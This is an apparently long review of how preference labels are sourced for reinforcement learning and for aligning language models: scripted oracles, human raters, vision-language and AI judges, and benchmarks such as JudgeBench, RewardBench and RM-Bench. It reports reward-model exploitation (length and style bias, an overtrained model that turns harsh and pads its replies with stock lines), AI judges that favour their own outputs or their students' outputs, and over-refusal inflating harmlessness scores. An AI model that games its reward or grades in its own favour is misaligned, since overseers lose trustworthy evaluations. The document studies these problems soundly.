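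The team compared the transformer with two other reward models, one that uses only the current step and one built on an LSTM, an older type of network with memory. They trained all three on human labels, then again on labels from a scripted teacher. Each score below is an average over four datasets, with eight runs per dataset. In the maze, walking and hopping tasks, random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The robot arm scores are success rates.

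| Tasks | Source of labels | Current step only | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | People | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| AntMaze | Script | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | 58.79 |
| Walking and hopping | People | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Walking and hopping | Script | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | 84.37 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |
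| Robot arm | Script | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | 78.56 |

For walking and hopping, the LSTM ranked first with scripted labels and the transformer ranked first with human labels. This reversal depends on one hopping dataset, where scores varied by 30 points or more between runs. Without that dataset, the transformer leads with both kinds of labels. The AntMaze results are stronger evidence of a difference between the labels. There, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew from 11 points with scripted labels to 25 with human labels, and on one maze dataset the LSTM's score fell from 67 to 20. A researcher who used only scripted labels would have picked the right algorithm for the mazes but badly underestimated its advantage over the LSTM.

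Kim and colleagues also compared scripted and human labels on the same clips and found that they often disagreed on every task. In one pair, the script scored the ant nearer the goal higher, but the human labeler preferred the other ant because the one nearer the goal was lying on its back. The team concluded that evaluation with scripted teachers can be misleading and called for a new benchmark.

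Even so, they scored the agents trained on human labels mainly on the benchmark's reward or success rate, reasoning that the labelers were experts who understood the tasks. But the labelers had often disagreed with that reward, so an agent could lose points for learning what the labelers wanted. The walker's reward counts forward speed, energy use and staying upright. An agent that learned to use both legs, as the labelers' rules required, would get no credit for it unless it also moved faster, used less energy or balanced better. The table therefore shows the effect of training on human labels, but not how people would judge the resulting behavior.

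In one small human comparison, the researchers watched pairs of AntMaze runs without knowing which reward model had trained which agent, skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally, and chose the better run. In 40 trials against each of the other reward models, they preferred the transformer's agents. Hiding the agents' identities was sensible, but the judges had also written the labels and invented the method, and with 40 trials a preference rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The comparison also covered only the mazes. Human judgments of the walkers would have been more revealing, because the reward there does not specify which legs the robot should use.

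### Vision-language models as labelers

More recent work replaces the labeler with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. This is an improvement in one respect because the training labels no longer come from the simulator's reward. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues collected images of an agent's behavior, asked such a model which of two images better fit the task, and trained a reward model on the answers. The vision-language model first analyzes the images in free-form text, then gives a preference. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compares this procedure with one that requires less computation because it asks for the preference directly, again by training a simulated arm in Meta-World.

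Another approach is to train a special-purpose judge. Liu, Bai and colleagues (*VLP*, 2025) trained a vision-language preference model on a dataset with "implicit preference orders". The word "implicit" suggests that the orders follow from how the team built the dataset, without anyone comparing the clips. If so, these are preferences in the same sense as pairs made from a correct and an incorrect solution.

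*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to trace every label. The researchers showed Google's Gemini the first, middle and last frames of two clips, along with a task description such as "to open the drawer", and asked which clip did the task better. Ten thousand comparisons took about ten hours. Their method, PLARE, then trained the robot's control program directly on the answers, without a reward model.

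Luu and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against labels computed from the simulator's reward. The two agreed on about 70% of comparisons for three Meta-World tasks and 81% for the fourth. They call the remaining labels incorrect, which is right if the labels are meant to match the reward. The inequality in the previous section can't settle whether those labels are also incorrect as predictions of human preferences, because nobody measured how often people disagree with the reward on these clips.

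The robots' success rates are better evidence. Averaged over four tasks, PLARE succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the RL-VLM-F method and 78% for an algorithm trained on perfect labels. Imitating the recorded data without preference labels gave 52%. The simulator wasn't used to write PLARE's labels, so this test is independent of the judge. The team did use the simulator's results to choose settings, since it reported the best level of dropout (a guard against learning from noisy labels) for each task. With one fixed level, the average would still have been about 69%.

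The simulator's check of whether a drawer is open is also close to a person's judgment, but the two may differ on how well the robot opened it. The project page for *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) describes simulated robots that completed their tasks inefficiently or only after several attempts. A success rate counts these as successes, although a person watching might be dissatisfied with them.

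PLARE's developers also ran two experiments without a simulator, in which a real robot arm had to lift a banana from a plate or open a white drawer. They recorded 100 attempts by controlling the arm from a keyboard, had Gemini label 1,000 comparisons, trained each method, and gave each ten trials. People judged whether the robot had succeeded, and PLARE had the highest success rate on both tasks.

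Here the training labels came from a model and the test labels from people, so neither set came from an oracle. The result is modest because ten trials can't separate methods that differ by one or two successes, and people judged only success, not the quality of the movements. One of the losing methods scores images by how well they match a sentence, and it may have been at a disadvantage because the paper lists its sentence for the real drawer as "the door of the safe is opened". This could be a misprint. Even with these limits, the trials are closer to the intended use than simulated runs are.

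### A claim to need half the human labels

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) claims that its method, PrefVLM, halves the human annotation needed. PrefVLM generates preference labels using a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence such as "Push and close a drawer". Where a label seems unreliable, the method asks for human feedback, which it also uses to adjust the model. The paper bases its claim on five Meta-World tasks with five runs each, in which PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. It also mentions robotic arms that people with limited mobility could teach.

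The paper doesn't state who gave the human feedback. It describes the networks, learning rates and camera angle, but doesn't mention recruitment, instructions, payment or labeling time. It also describes PEBBLE as a method that uses human feedback, although the Meta-World results in *PEBBLE* came from a scripted teacher.

In a later version, retitled *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) rename the method ROVED. They replace "human feedback" with "oracle feedback" almost throughout and explain that the oracle may be a human or a large vision-language model. They report savings of 50% to 80% on eight tasks. They identify Gemini as the oracle in one set of experiments, but don't state where the oracle's labels came from for the main results.

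People are unlikely to have supplied the labels, because so many were needed. PEBBLE uses labels for clips that the agent has just produced, so each run needs fresh ones. The main comparison in the first version tested PrefVLM with 1,000 labels and PEBBLE with 1,000 and again with 2,000, for five runs of each of five tasks, which would have taken 100,000 labels. The later version's project page lists 5,000, 15,000 and 25,000 labels for three settings of the drawer-opening task alone, which makes 225,000 over five runs. At the pace of Christiano's contractors, people would have needed roughly 190 to 310 hours to label that one task. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 84 hours for 10,000 human preferences, which would bring the total to nearly 1,900 hours. A team that had organized so much human labor would probably have mentioned it. The labels more likely came from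 a scripted teacher, but this is an inference from the numbers, and neither version confirms it or rules it out.

If a script did supply the labels, the experiments show that an image-matching model can reduce the number of queries to a reward function, but not that it halves the work for people. PrefVLM refers its most uncertain pairs to the teacher, presumably including some whose clips look much alike. A perfect scripted teacher can tell these clips apart by a tiny difference in reward. A person may have no idea which is better, and the first version's labels don't allow for ties, so the saving with real people could be smaller. A test with a few labelers on one task would show whether it is.

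### Simulated people in language research

Language model researchers have used the same method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far developers can train against a reward model before the answers get worse. Doing this with people would have been very expensive, so they replaced the human labelers with a fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labeled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and it also scored the answers produced by optimizing against those models. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

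This is B-Pref's design with a learned function in place of a simulator's reward. Human preferences were used to train the gold model, but no people judged the final answers. The curves therefore show how the smaller reward models' scores diverge from those of the gold model they learned from. Human approval could well start to fall before the gold score does. If the gold model overrates long answers, the smaller models will learn to overrate them too, and the gold score won't reflect the harm.

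Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) checked their simulation against people much more thoroughly in *AlpacaFarm*. They prompted language models to act as annotators and flipped some of the labels at random, much as B-Pref's careless teacher does. These annotators agreed with the majority of human labelers about 65% of the time, compared with about 66% for individual people. The team then trained models with the same set of methods on simulated labels and on human labels. Simulated annotators ranked the models trained on simulated labels, people ranked those trained on human labels, and the two rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.98.

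None of the robotics studies ran this complete comparison. Preference Transformer came closest, with human labels for training and a small human comparison at the end, but its main scores came from the simulator. AlpacaFarm's result gives researchers good reason to use its simulated annotators to choose among similar methods for training models to follow instructions. It is weaker support for using them on a new kind of method, particularly one that could learn to exploit simulated preferences that people don't share.

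## AI and human preference labels compared by human raters

Researchers can test whether AI labels work as well as human ones, without an oracle, by training one model on each kind and asking people which model they prefer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, and raters liked the two models about equally. This is good evidence about tasks that ordinary raters can judge, but they can't judge many of the tasks for which developers most want AI judges.

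### What Constitutional AI replaced

RLAIF began with Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which replaced only some of the human labels. It trained a reward model on 182,831 comparisons in which a language model picked the less harmful answer and 135,296 in which people picked the more helpful one. The model that wrote and revised the first training answers had also learned helpfulness from human preferences.

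Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models and judged the one trained on AI harm labels to be less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. The comparison wasn't fair because the human labels had been collected under older instructions. The people who supplied them had only compared answers for harm, which probably rewarded evasive refusals. For the final test, the researchers hired workers from a different company and told them to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. Bai and colleagues point out this change in instructions.

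"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also reports that too much training on the AI labels made the model overly harsh or led it to add lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The reward model had reinforced this habit, and people recognized it as a fault only by reading the replies.

### Training one model on each kind of label

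Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels more directly. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label pairs of answers from existing datasets in which a person had chosen between the two. The datasets covered summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For summaries, the prompt defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, and asked the model to explain which summary was better. The researchers then measured the probability that its next word would be "1" or "2". They did this twice for each pair, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the results, because the model favored the same position both times in 18% of pairs. The smallest version of PaLM 2 did so in 56%.

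With the best prompts Lee and colleagues tried, the AI labels matched the human choice for 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. They compare the 78% with earlier estimates that human labelers agree with one another on 73% to 77% of summaries. This comparison probably favors the model, because the researchers measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeler was highly confident.

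They next fitted one reward model to the AI labels and another to the human labels, and used each to train a copy of the same small language model. The baseline was that small model before preference training. For summaries, the baseline had been trained to imitate the summaries in the Reddit dataset (supervised fine-tuning). Three raters read each post or conversation and ranked the models' answers without ties.

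| Share of comparisons won | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For harmless dialogue, raters marked each reply as harmful or harmless. They marked 88% of the RLAIF model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

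The adjusted figures correct for length, because people tend to prefer longer answers. The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters, the RLHF summaries 161, and the baseline's 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. More than half of the advantage over the baseline disappeared, but AI and human labels lost about the same amount. Length therefore weakens the evidence that preference training improves summaries, but it has much less effect on the evidence that the two kinds of label are equally good. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after the length correction.

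The final human comparison was necessary. On held-out human choices about summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels was right 74% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 79%. For helpful dialogue the gap was wider, at 68% and 76%. People liked the resulting models equally, although the accuracy scores alone would have suggested that AI labels were worse. Another experiment compared AI labels from a short prompt with labels from a detailed one. The short prompt gave the more accurate reward model (78% against 74%), but raters preferred the summaries that resulted from the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

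### What the tie supports

"Equally preferred" here means that the win rates did not differ significantly from 50%. The researchers collected about 2,000 items for rating across all their comparisons. If one comparison used 400 of them, its margin of error would be about five percentage points, so a real preference of 53 to 47 could easily go undetected. Still, a large difference in quality on these tasks is unlikely.

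Raters can check the answers in these tasks. In one example from the paper, a teenager bought a computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000, but the RLAIF summary gives the computer's price as 7,000. A rater can catch this by reading the short post, although a hurried one might not. A rater comparing two summaries of a patient's medical records, or two proofs, might be unable to catch a similar mistake and would have to go by how confident and well organized the answers looked. AI labels could then tie with human labels because both rewarded that appearance. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

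The 88% harmlessness score also needs a measure of helpfulness beside it, because a model that refused every request would probably score near 100%.

In one experiment on helpful dialogue, the researchers had a model score answers from 1 to 10 and used the scores to train a copy of that same model. People preferred the trained copy to the original 66% of the time. The evaluation was not circular because people compared the two models, even though the model had judged its own answers during training.

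### A stronger critic

Lee and colleagues' labeler was much larger than the model it trained, so some of the improvement over the baseline may have come from learning from a better model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this explanation on openly available models such as Llama and Mistral. In a common recipe, a model first imitates GPT-3.5's answers and then learns from the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model. The preference step usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing.

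This explanation can account for only part of Lee and colleagues' gains. When they used a labeler the same size as the model being trained, people still preferred the result to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large labeler. The explanation also doesn't affect the tie between AI and human labels, because Sharma and colleagues asked whether AI preferences are worth collecting when the same model could write good answers for other models to imitate.

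Sharma and colleagues used no human raters. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, using the same prompt it had used to label the training pairs. In some experiments, Claude did both the labeling and the comparing instead. They argue that this setup favored the RLAIF models, which were trained on the grader's own preferences and still didn't win. The argument assumes that GPT-4 doesn't similarly favor models that imitate its answers.

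### When the final rater is also a model

Later experiments cast doubt on that assumption. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favors its "students", models trained on its output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller model to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students in pairs.

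If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, their leakage score for two models simplifies to

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right)$$

The score is zero if both judges give the student the same share of wins. If GPT-4o gave its own student 62% of the wins and Gemini gave that student 38%, the score would be 24%. The average score for these two models over two benchmarks was 23.6% when the student was Mistral 7B and 27.9% when it was the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. The scores for Llama and Gemini were 16.4% and 21.9%, and those for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero. Every large score involves Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may simply have similar preferences.

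Li and colleagues then varied the connection between student and judge, using Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the student learned | Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | The model that wrote them | 23.6% |
| Imitating answers from an earlier student | The model that taught the earlier student | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Imitating answers | A close relative of the model that wrote them | 8.9% |
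| Imitating answers | An older relative of the model that wrote them | 2.8% |
| Training on preference labels | The model that supplied the labels | 5.2% |
| Seeing four sample answers in the prompt | The model that wrote them | −2.7% |

The relevant leakage figure for RLAIF is the 5.2%, which is fairly small. Leakage is much larger for imitation, which is a problem for Sharma and colleagues' result. Their winning models were trained to imitate GPT-4 and then graded by GPT-4, so they may have won partly on style. Their conclusion could still be right, but human raters would need to confirm it.

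The judges seem unable to identify the answers they favor. When Li and colleagues asked them to pick out their own students' answers, they did little or no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the answers do carry some trace of their source. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

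A leakage score compares judges only with one another, so it can't show which is closer to human judgments. To test this, Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of errors in the student's favor was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of errors against the student. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. An unrelated judge might also overrate Vicuna, so comparing its errors on the same pairs would show how much of the gap comes from GPT-4's relationship to the student.

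The more obvious version of this bias is self-preference, in which a judge favors its own answers. In a small comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it was the judge, than on LMArena, where users vote. Three Vicuna models also ranked higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, by an average of 1.33 places. Differences this small, in so few models, could have many causes.

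Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Measuring the bias requires an independent verdict on which answer is better, which often comes from another model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its "gold judges". If they share the tested judge's preferences, the measurement will miss some of the bias.

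Researchers still often use models for both labeling and grading. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a language model to label training pairs, for scale and reproducibility, and one of its tests is AlpacaEval 2, which is graded by a model. Training on a dataset's original pairs improved scores by 3.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.9 on grade-school mathematics, while training on randomly chosen pairs improved them by 7.7 and 2.4. The mathematics test is graded with an answer key, so neither test can show which pairs produce answers that people prefer.

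### Unstable human answers

Using human raters avoids leakage between models, but it assumes that the raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often don't. They draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and make up preferences on the spot. In the PRISM dataset, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

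When the same person rated two similar items, the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20% of the pairs from PRISM and 36% of those from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is. Some of the paired PluriHarms requests weren't equivalent and deserved different ratings. For the three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

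The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, but it should not favor one side on average.

These results come mostly from ratings on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering raters would produce better reward models. They extend their warning to AI judges because researchers usually validate those against human ratings.

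If a labeler chooses at random on some items, no judge will match more than half of those labels on average, so 78% agreement must reflect some consistent pattern in the labels. That pattern could still be a bias that the judge and the labelers share, such as favoring longer responses.

Random answers are a more serious problem when the result is a tie. Suppose raters really prefer one model's summaries 60% of the time, but choose at random on half of the items. The observed win rate will be 55%, which may not differ significantly from 50% in a small study. Lee and colleagues' raters weren't choosing at random throughout, because they clearly preferred both trained models to the baseline. But the RLAIF and RLHF summaries were often similar, and raters may have had no firm opinion about which was better. Having the same raters repeat some of those comparisons would help distinguish indifference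 from carelessness.

### Combining people and models

Recent work has moved away from choosing one source of labels. Lee and colleagues had earlier trained a reward model on human and AI labels together, but this didn't help. The combined model beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

Having people label particular items seems to work better. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with labels from GPT-4o and asks people to label selected comparisons. Accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for only 6% of a dialogue dataset, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of a summarization dataset.

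*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several ways of labeling the same human-verified examples. On the two measures reported, a language model alone agreed with the verified labels 75% and 63% of the time, while people working without AI tools agreed 81% and 76% of the time. A model guided by human judgments and given relevant retrieved examples reached 93% and 84%. People trailed the guided model especially on objective tasks, where they couldn't use AI tools to check facts. The test may favor the guided model if the people who verified the labels had such tools. Even so, people working without AI tools are no longer an obvious upper limit on label quality.

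Both studies measure agreement with labels, and Lee and colleagues' results showed that a reward model's agreement with human labels can poorly predict which trained model people will prefer. PaLM 2 is also several generations old. Current models are probably better labelers, but their answers are also harder for ordinary raters to judge, so repeating the experiment today would often require experts. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses experts in this way, testing judges and reward models on pairs of AI-generated hypotheses that scientists had scored differently. A judge that passes such a test can predict which hypothesis a scientist will rate higher, though the scientist may not know which one is true.

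## Judges trained and tested on problems with checkable answers

When people can't tell which of two answers is right, researchers can use problems that have an answer key. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* for testing judges this way on hard questions, because crowdworkers short of time may favor whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. Answer keys also make labels easy to produce, so a team can train a judge on hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers have trained many recent judges on such labels and tested them on more of the same kind. The resulting scores are sound evidence of how well the judges do on problems with a key, but developers often want to use the judges on problems without one.

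### Training a judge on an oracle's labels

The usual recipe has six steps:

1. Collect problems that come with answer keys or unit tests.
2. Have a language model answer each problem several times.
3. Grade every answer by comparing it with the key or running the tests.
4. Pair a right answer with a wrong one. Problems that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, supply no pairs.
5. Show the judge the problem and the two answers, without the grades, and have it write out its reasoning and choose one.
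6. Reward the judge for choosing the right answer, so that the reasoning behind good choices becomes more likely.

In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train a small model to judge computer programs. The judge earned a reward of 1 for choosing a program that passed its unit tests, 0.5 for choosing one that failed, and 0 for a reply in the wrong format. Its training problems came from programming contests held before August 2024. For the judge's test, a stronger model wrote four programs for each of 131 newer problems. The judge compared each problem's programs in pairs, and the one with the most wins was its final choice.

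That choice passed the tests on 84.7% of problems, compared with 76.0% for a random choice. The choice could not affect the result on most of these problems, because all four programs passed on 63.4% of them and none passed on another 13%. On the remaining 31 or so problems, JURIST chose a passing program on about 28, a larger judge called DeepSeek GRM did so on about 26, and a random choice would do so on 16 or 17. JURIST can clearly predict test results on new contest problems, but its lead over the larger judge is only about two problems.

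In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) set out to build a judge for all kinds of tasks using "verifiable rewards". The reward is 1 if the judge's verdict matches a stored label and 0 if it doesn't. "Verifiable" refers only to this match, which a program can check wherever the label came from. The labels for exam questions and grade-school mathematics came from answer keys, and those for some older public data came from people. For style, the team generated pairs of contrasting replies and had a language model pick the one that fit the requested style.

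Training raised the score of the team's 7-billion-parameter judge from 23.2 to 63.1 on JudgeBench, where an oracle supplies the labels, but only from 57.1 to 60.5 on JudgerBenchV2, the team's own benchmark of everyday user questions. The two scores use different scales, so this comparison is only suggestive. JudgerBenchV2 also has no human labels and instead treats the majority verdict of three language models as correct. This is another case of incorporation bias, because one of those three models, DeepSeek-V3, is also scored on the benchmark and has the highest score in the team's results.

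### How the benchmarks get their labels

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench in much the same way as a training set. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, graded the answers, and kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The resulting 350 pairs cover college-level knowledge (154), reasoning puzzles (98), mathematics (56) and programming (42). Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, a judge can't succeed by recognizing the style of a better model. The automatic checker had marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting, so the team also had a second model grade the answers and dropped those on which the two disagreed.

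Each judge sees every pair twice, in both orders, and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts. Tan and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than guessing, which seems too harsh, because a judge that flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs. One that always chose the first answer would score zero. Reward models score each answer separately, so order doesn't affect their verdicts, and guessing would give them 50%. The benchmark therefore favors reward models over prompted judges.

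The team then asked the same models to solve the problems directly.

| Model | Solved the problem | Chose the right answer from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The models' solving and judging abilities are close overall, possibly because a judge can solve the problem itself and pick the answer that agrees with its own. The prompt in this experiment tells the judge to write its own answer first. This method works for grading mathematics, but not for comparing two poems, because there is no correct answer for either poem to match. Solving ability doesn't fully explain the judging results, since the models were better at solving the programming problems than at judging them, and better at judging the mathematics than at solving it. Still, a high JudgeBench score could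 come largely from a skill that open-ended tasks don't require.

Tan and colleagues hold that a judge should consider first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. They don't present JudgeBench as a test of preference. One answer in each pair is wrong, so a perfect score doesn't show how well the judge would choose between two correct answers, which is often what people disagree about.

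Other benchmarks mix several sources of labels. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used test of reward models, covers chat, reasoning and safety. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of its chat examples come from earlier preference datasets and have hand-checked labels, while its programming examples pair correct code with buggy code. The paper also reports that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF.

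*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *RewardBench*, gives each reward model four answers to choose from, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. It tests accuracy rather than preference because preferences are subjective, but a program supplies the labels in only one of its six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | How the team decided which answers were right |
|---|---|---|
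| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree, with spot checks |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a rule such as avoiding the letter "u"; the team then checked quality |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check of each |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied a rubric, then a manual check of each |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers responded to a slightly altered prompt |
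| Ties | 102 | The team wrote questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow |

Factuality and focus make up 52% of the prompts, and nobody checked every label in either. A reward model could lose points on factuality by being right where both labeling models were wrong. Malik and colleagues found that in actual use, the benchmark's scores predicted well how useful a reward model would be for picking the best of several answers. The scores were less reliable for RLHF, because a high-scoring reward model could give poor results if it came from a different model family than the model being trained.

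*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can ignore style. In one example, a correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second answer is wrong because it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A third repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. One reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the longest answer scored highest despite its error. The benchmark has three versions of every answer, from concise to elaborately formatted, and its "hard" score covers comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

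Unit tests and answer keys supply the labels for 757 of RM-Bench's 1,327 items. For the 129 chat items, the team had GPT-4o write an answer, inserted factual errors into a copy, and asked people to confirm that the original was right and the copy wrong. They also removed prompts that didn't involve factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?". The chat score therefore measures how well a reward model catches factual errors in conversation. This matters to users, but the score doesn't measure how well the model predicts which of two accurate replies they would prefer.

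### A high score and a wider claim

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports an RM-Bench score of 90.8 for its judge of open-ended answers in Indian languages, compared with 87.3 for a judge nine times its size.

| RM-Bench score | Indic judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 76.1 | 76.5 |
| Mathematics | 93.9 | 96.9 |
| Programming | 84.4 | 81.4 |
| Safety | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Average of the four domains | 87.5 | 87.3 |
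| Reported overall score | 90.8 | 87.3 |

Each judge's reported overall score matches the average of its results on easy, normal and hard comparisons. The larger judge's four domain scores average 87.3, the same as its overall score, but the Indic judge's average 87.5, more than three points below its overall score. Either one of the Indic judge's scores is wrong or the developers averaged them differently. If the domain scores are right, the two judges are about equal, and the smaller Indic judge is slightly behind on chat, the domain closest to its intended use.

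Even if undisputed, the score of 90.8 on RM-Bench would be narrow evidence. The benchmark's prompts are in English, and most of its labels come from programs. The developers acknowledge that they have no human check of the judge in Indian languages. When they trained a model against the judge, the gains they highlighted were also on tests that a program can score, including 13.2 points on programming and 8.8 on a broad exam. These gains show that the judge can be a useful reward, but not whether a Tamil speaker would find the new replies more helpful.

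Training with the judge also gave the model some bad habits. When a question called for a short phrase copied from a passage, the model began putting the phrase in a full sentence, and its scores for overlap with the expected answer fell by 24 to 38 points. When asked to translate into English, it often copied the original text instead, and the share of its output in the English alphabet fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The RM-Bench score did not reveal either problem.

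### Checking each step of a solution

The clearest evidence about oracle labels comes from process reward models, which score every step of a solution, not only its final answer. Researchers have trained some on labels derived from an answer key and others on labels from people, then compared both kinds of model with human verdicts on the same kind of step.

An answer key contains only the final answer, so it can't grade a step directly. Math-Shepherd, a method published in 2024, gets around this by cutting a solution off after the step in question and having a model continue from there several times. With eight continuations, the label for step $t$ is

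$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the right answer}}{8}$$

If six of the eight continuations succeed, the step gets a score of 0.75. Some researchers simply label a step correct if any continuation succeeds. Labeling steps from continuations takes computing time but no human reader, whereas the main human-labeled dataset, PRM800K, required detailed instructions and a lot of paid work.

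The label measures how likely a model is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. Suppose the problem is to count the primes below 20, and a step lists them as 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 17. The list wrongly includes 9 and leaves out 19, but it still has eight entries, which is the right answer. Every continuation that simply counts them will succeed, so the false step scores 1. Conversely, a sound first step in an olympiad problem can score 0 because the model isn't good enough to finish.

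These errors needn't be rare. If a model reaches the right answer from some step with probability $p$, at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. When $p = 0.1$, the simplified rule will therefore label a false step correct 57% of the time and a sound step wrong 43% of the time. With more continuations, the rule would label more sound steps correct, but also more false ones.

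In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used two tests to compare step-checkers trained on labels from answer keys, a language model that read each step, and people. In Best-of-8, a model answered each problem eight times, the step-checker picked one solution, and the answer key graded it. In ProcessBench, the step-checker had to find the first wrong step in each solution, which people had already marked, or recognize that there was none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, so a checker can't do well by approving everything.

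| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8, graded by answer key | ProcessBench, graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Answer key, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

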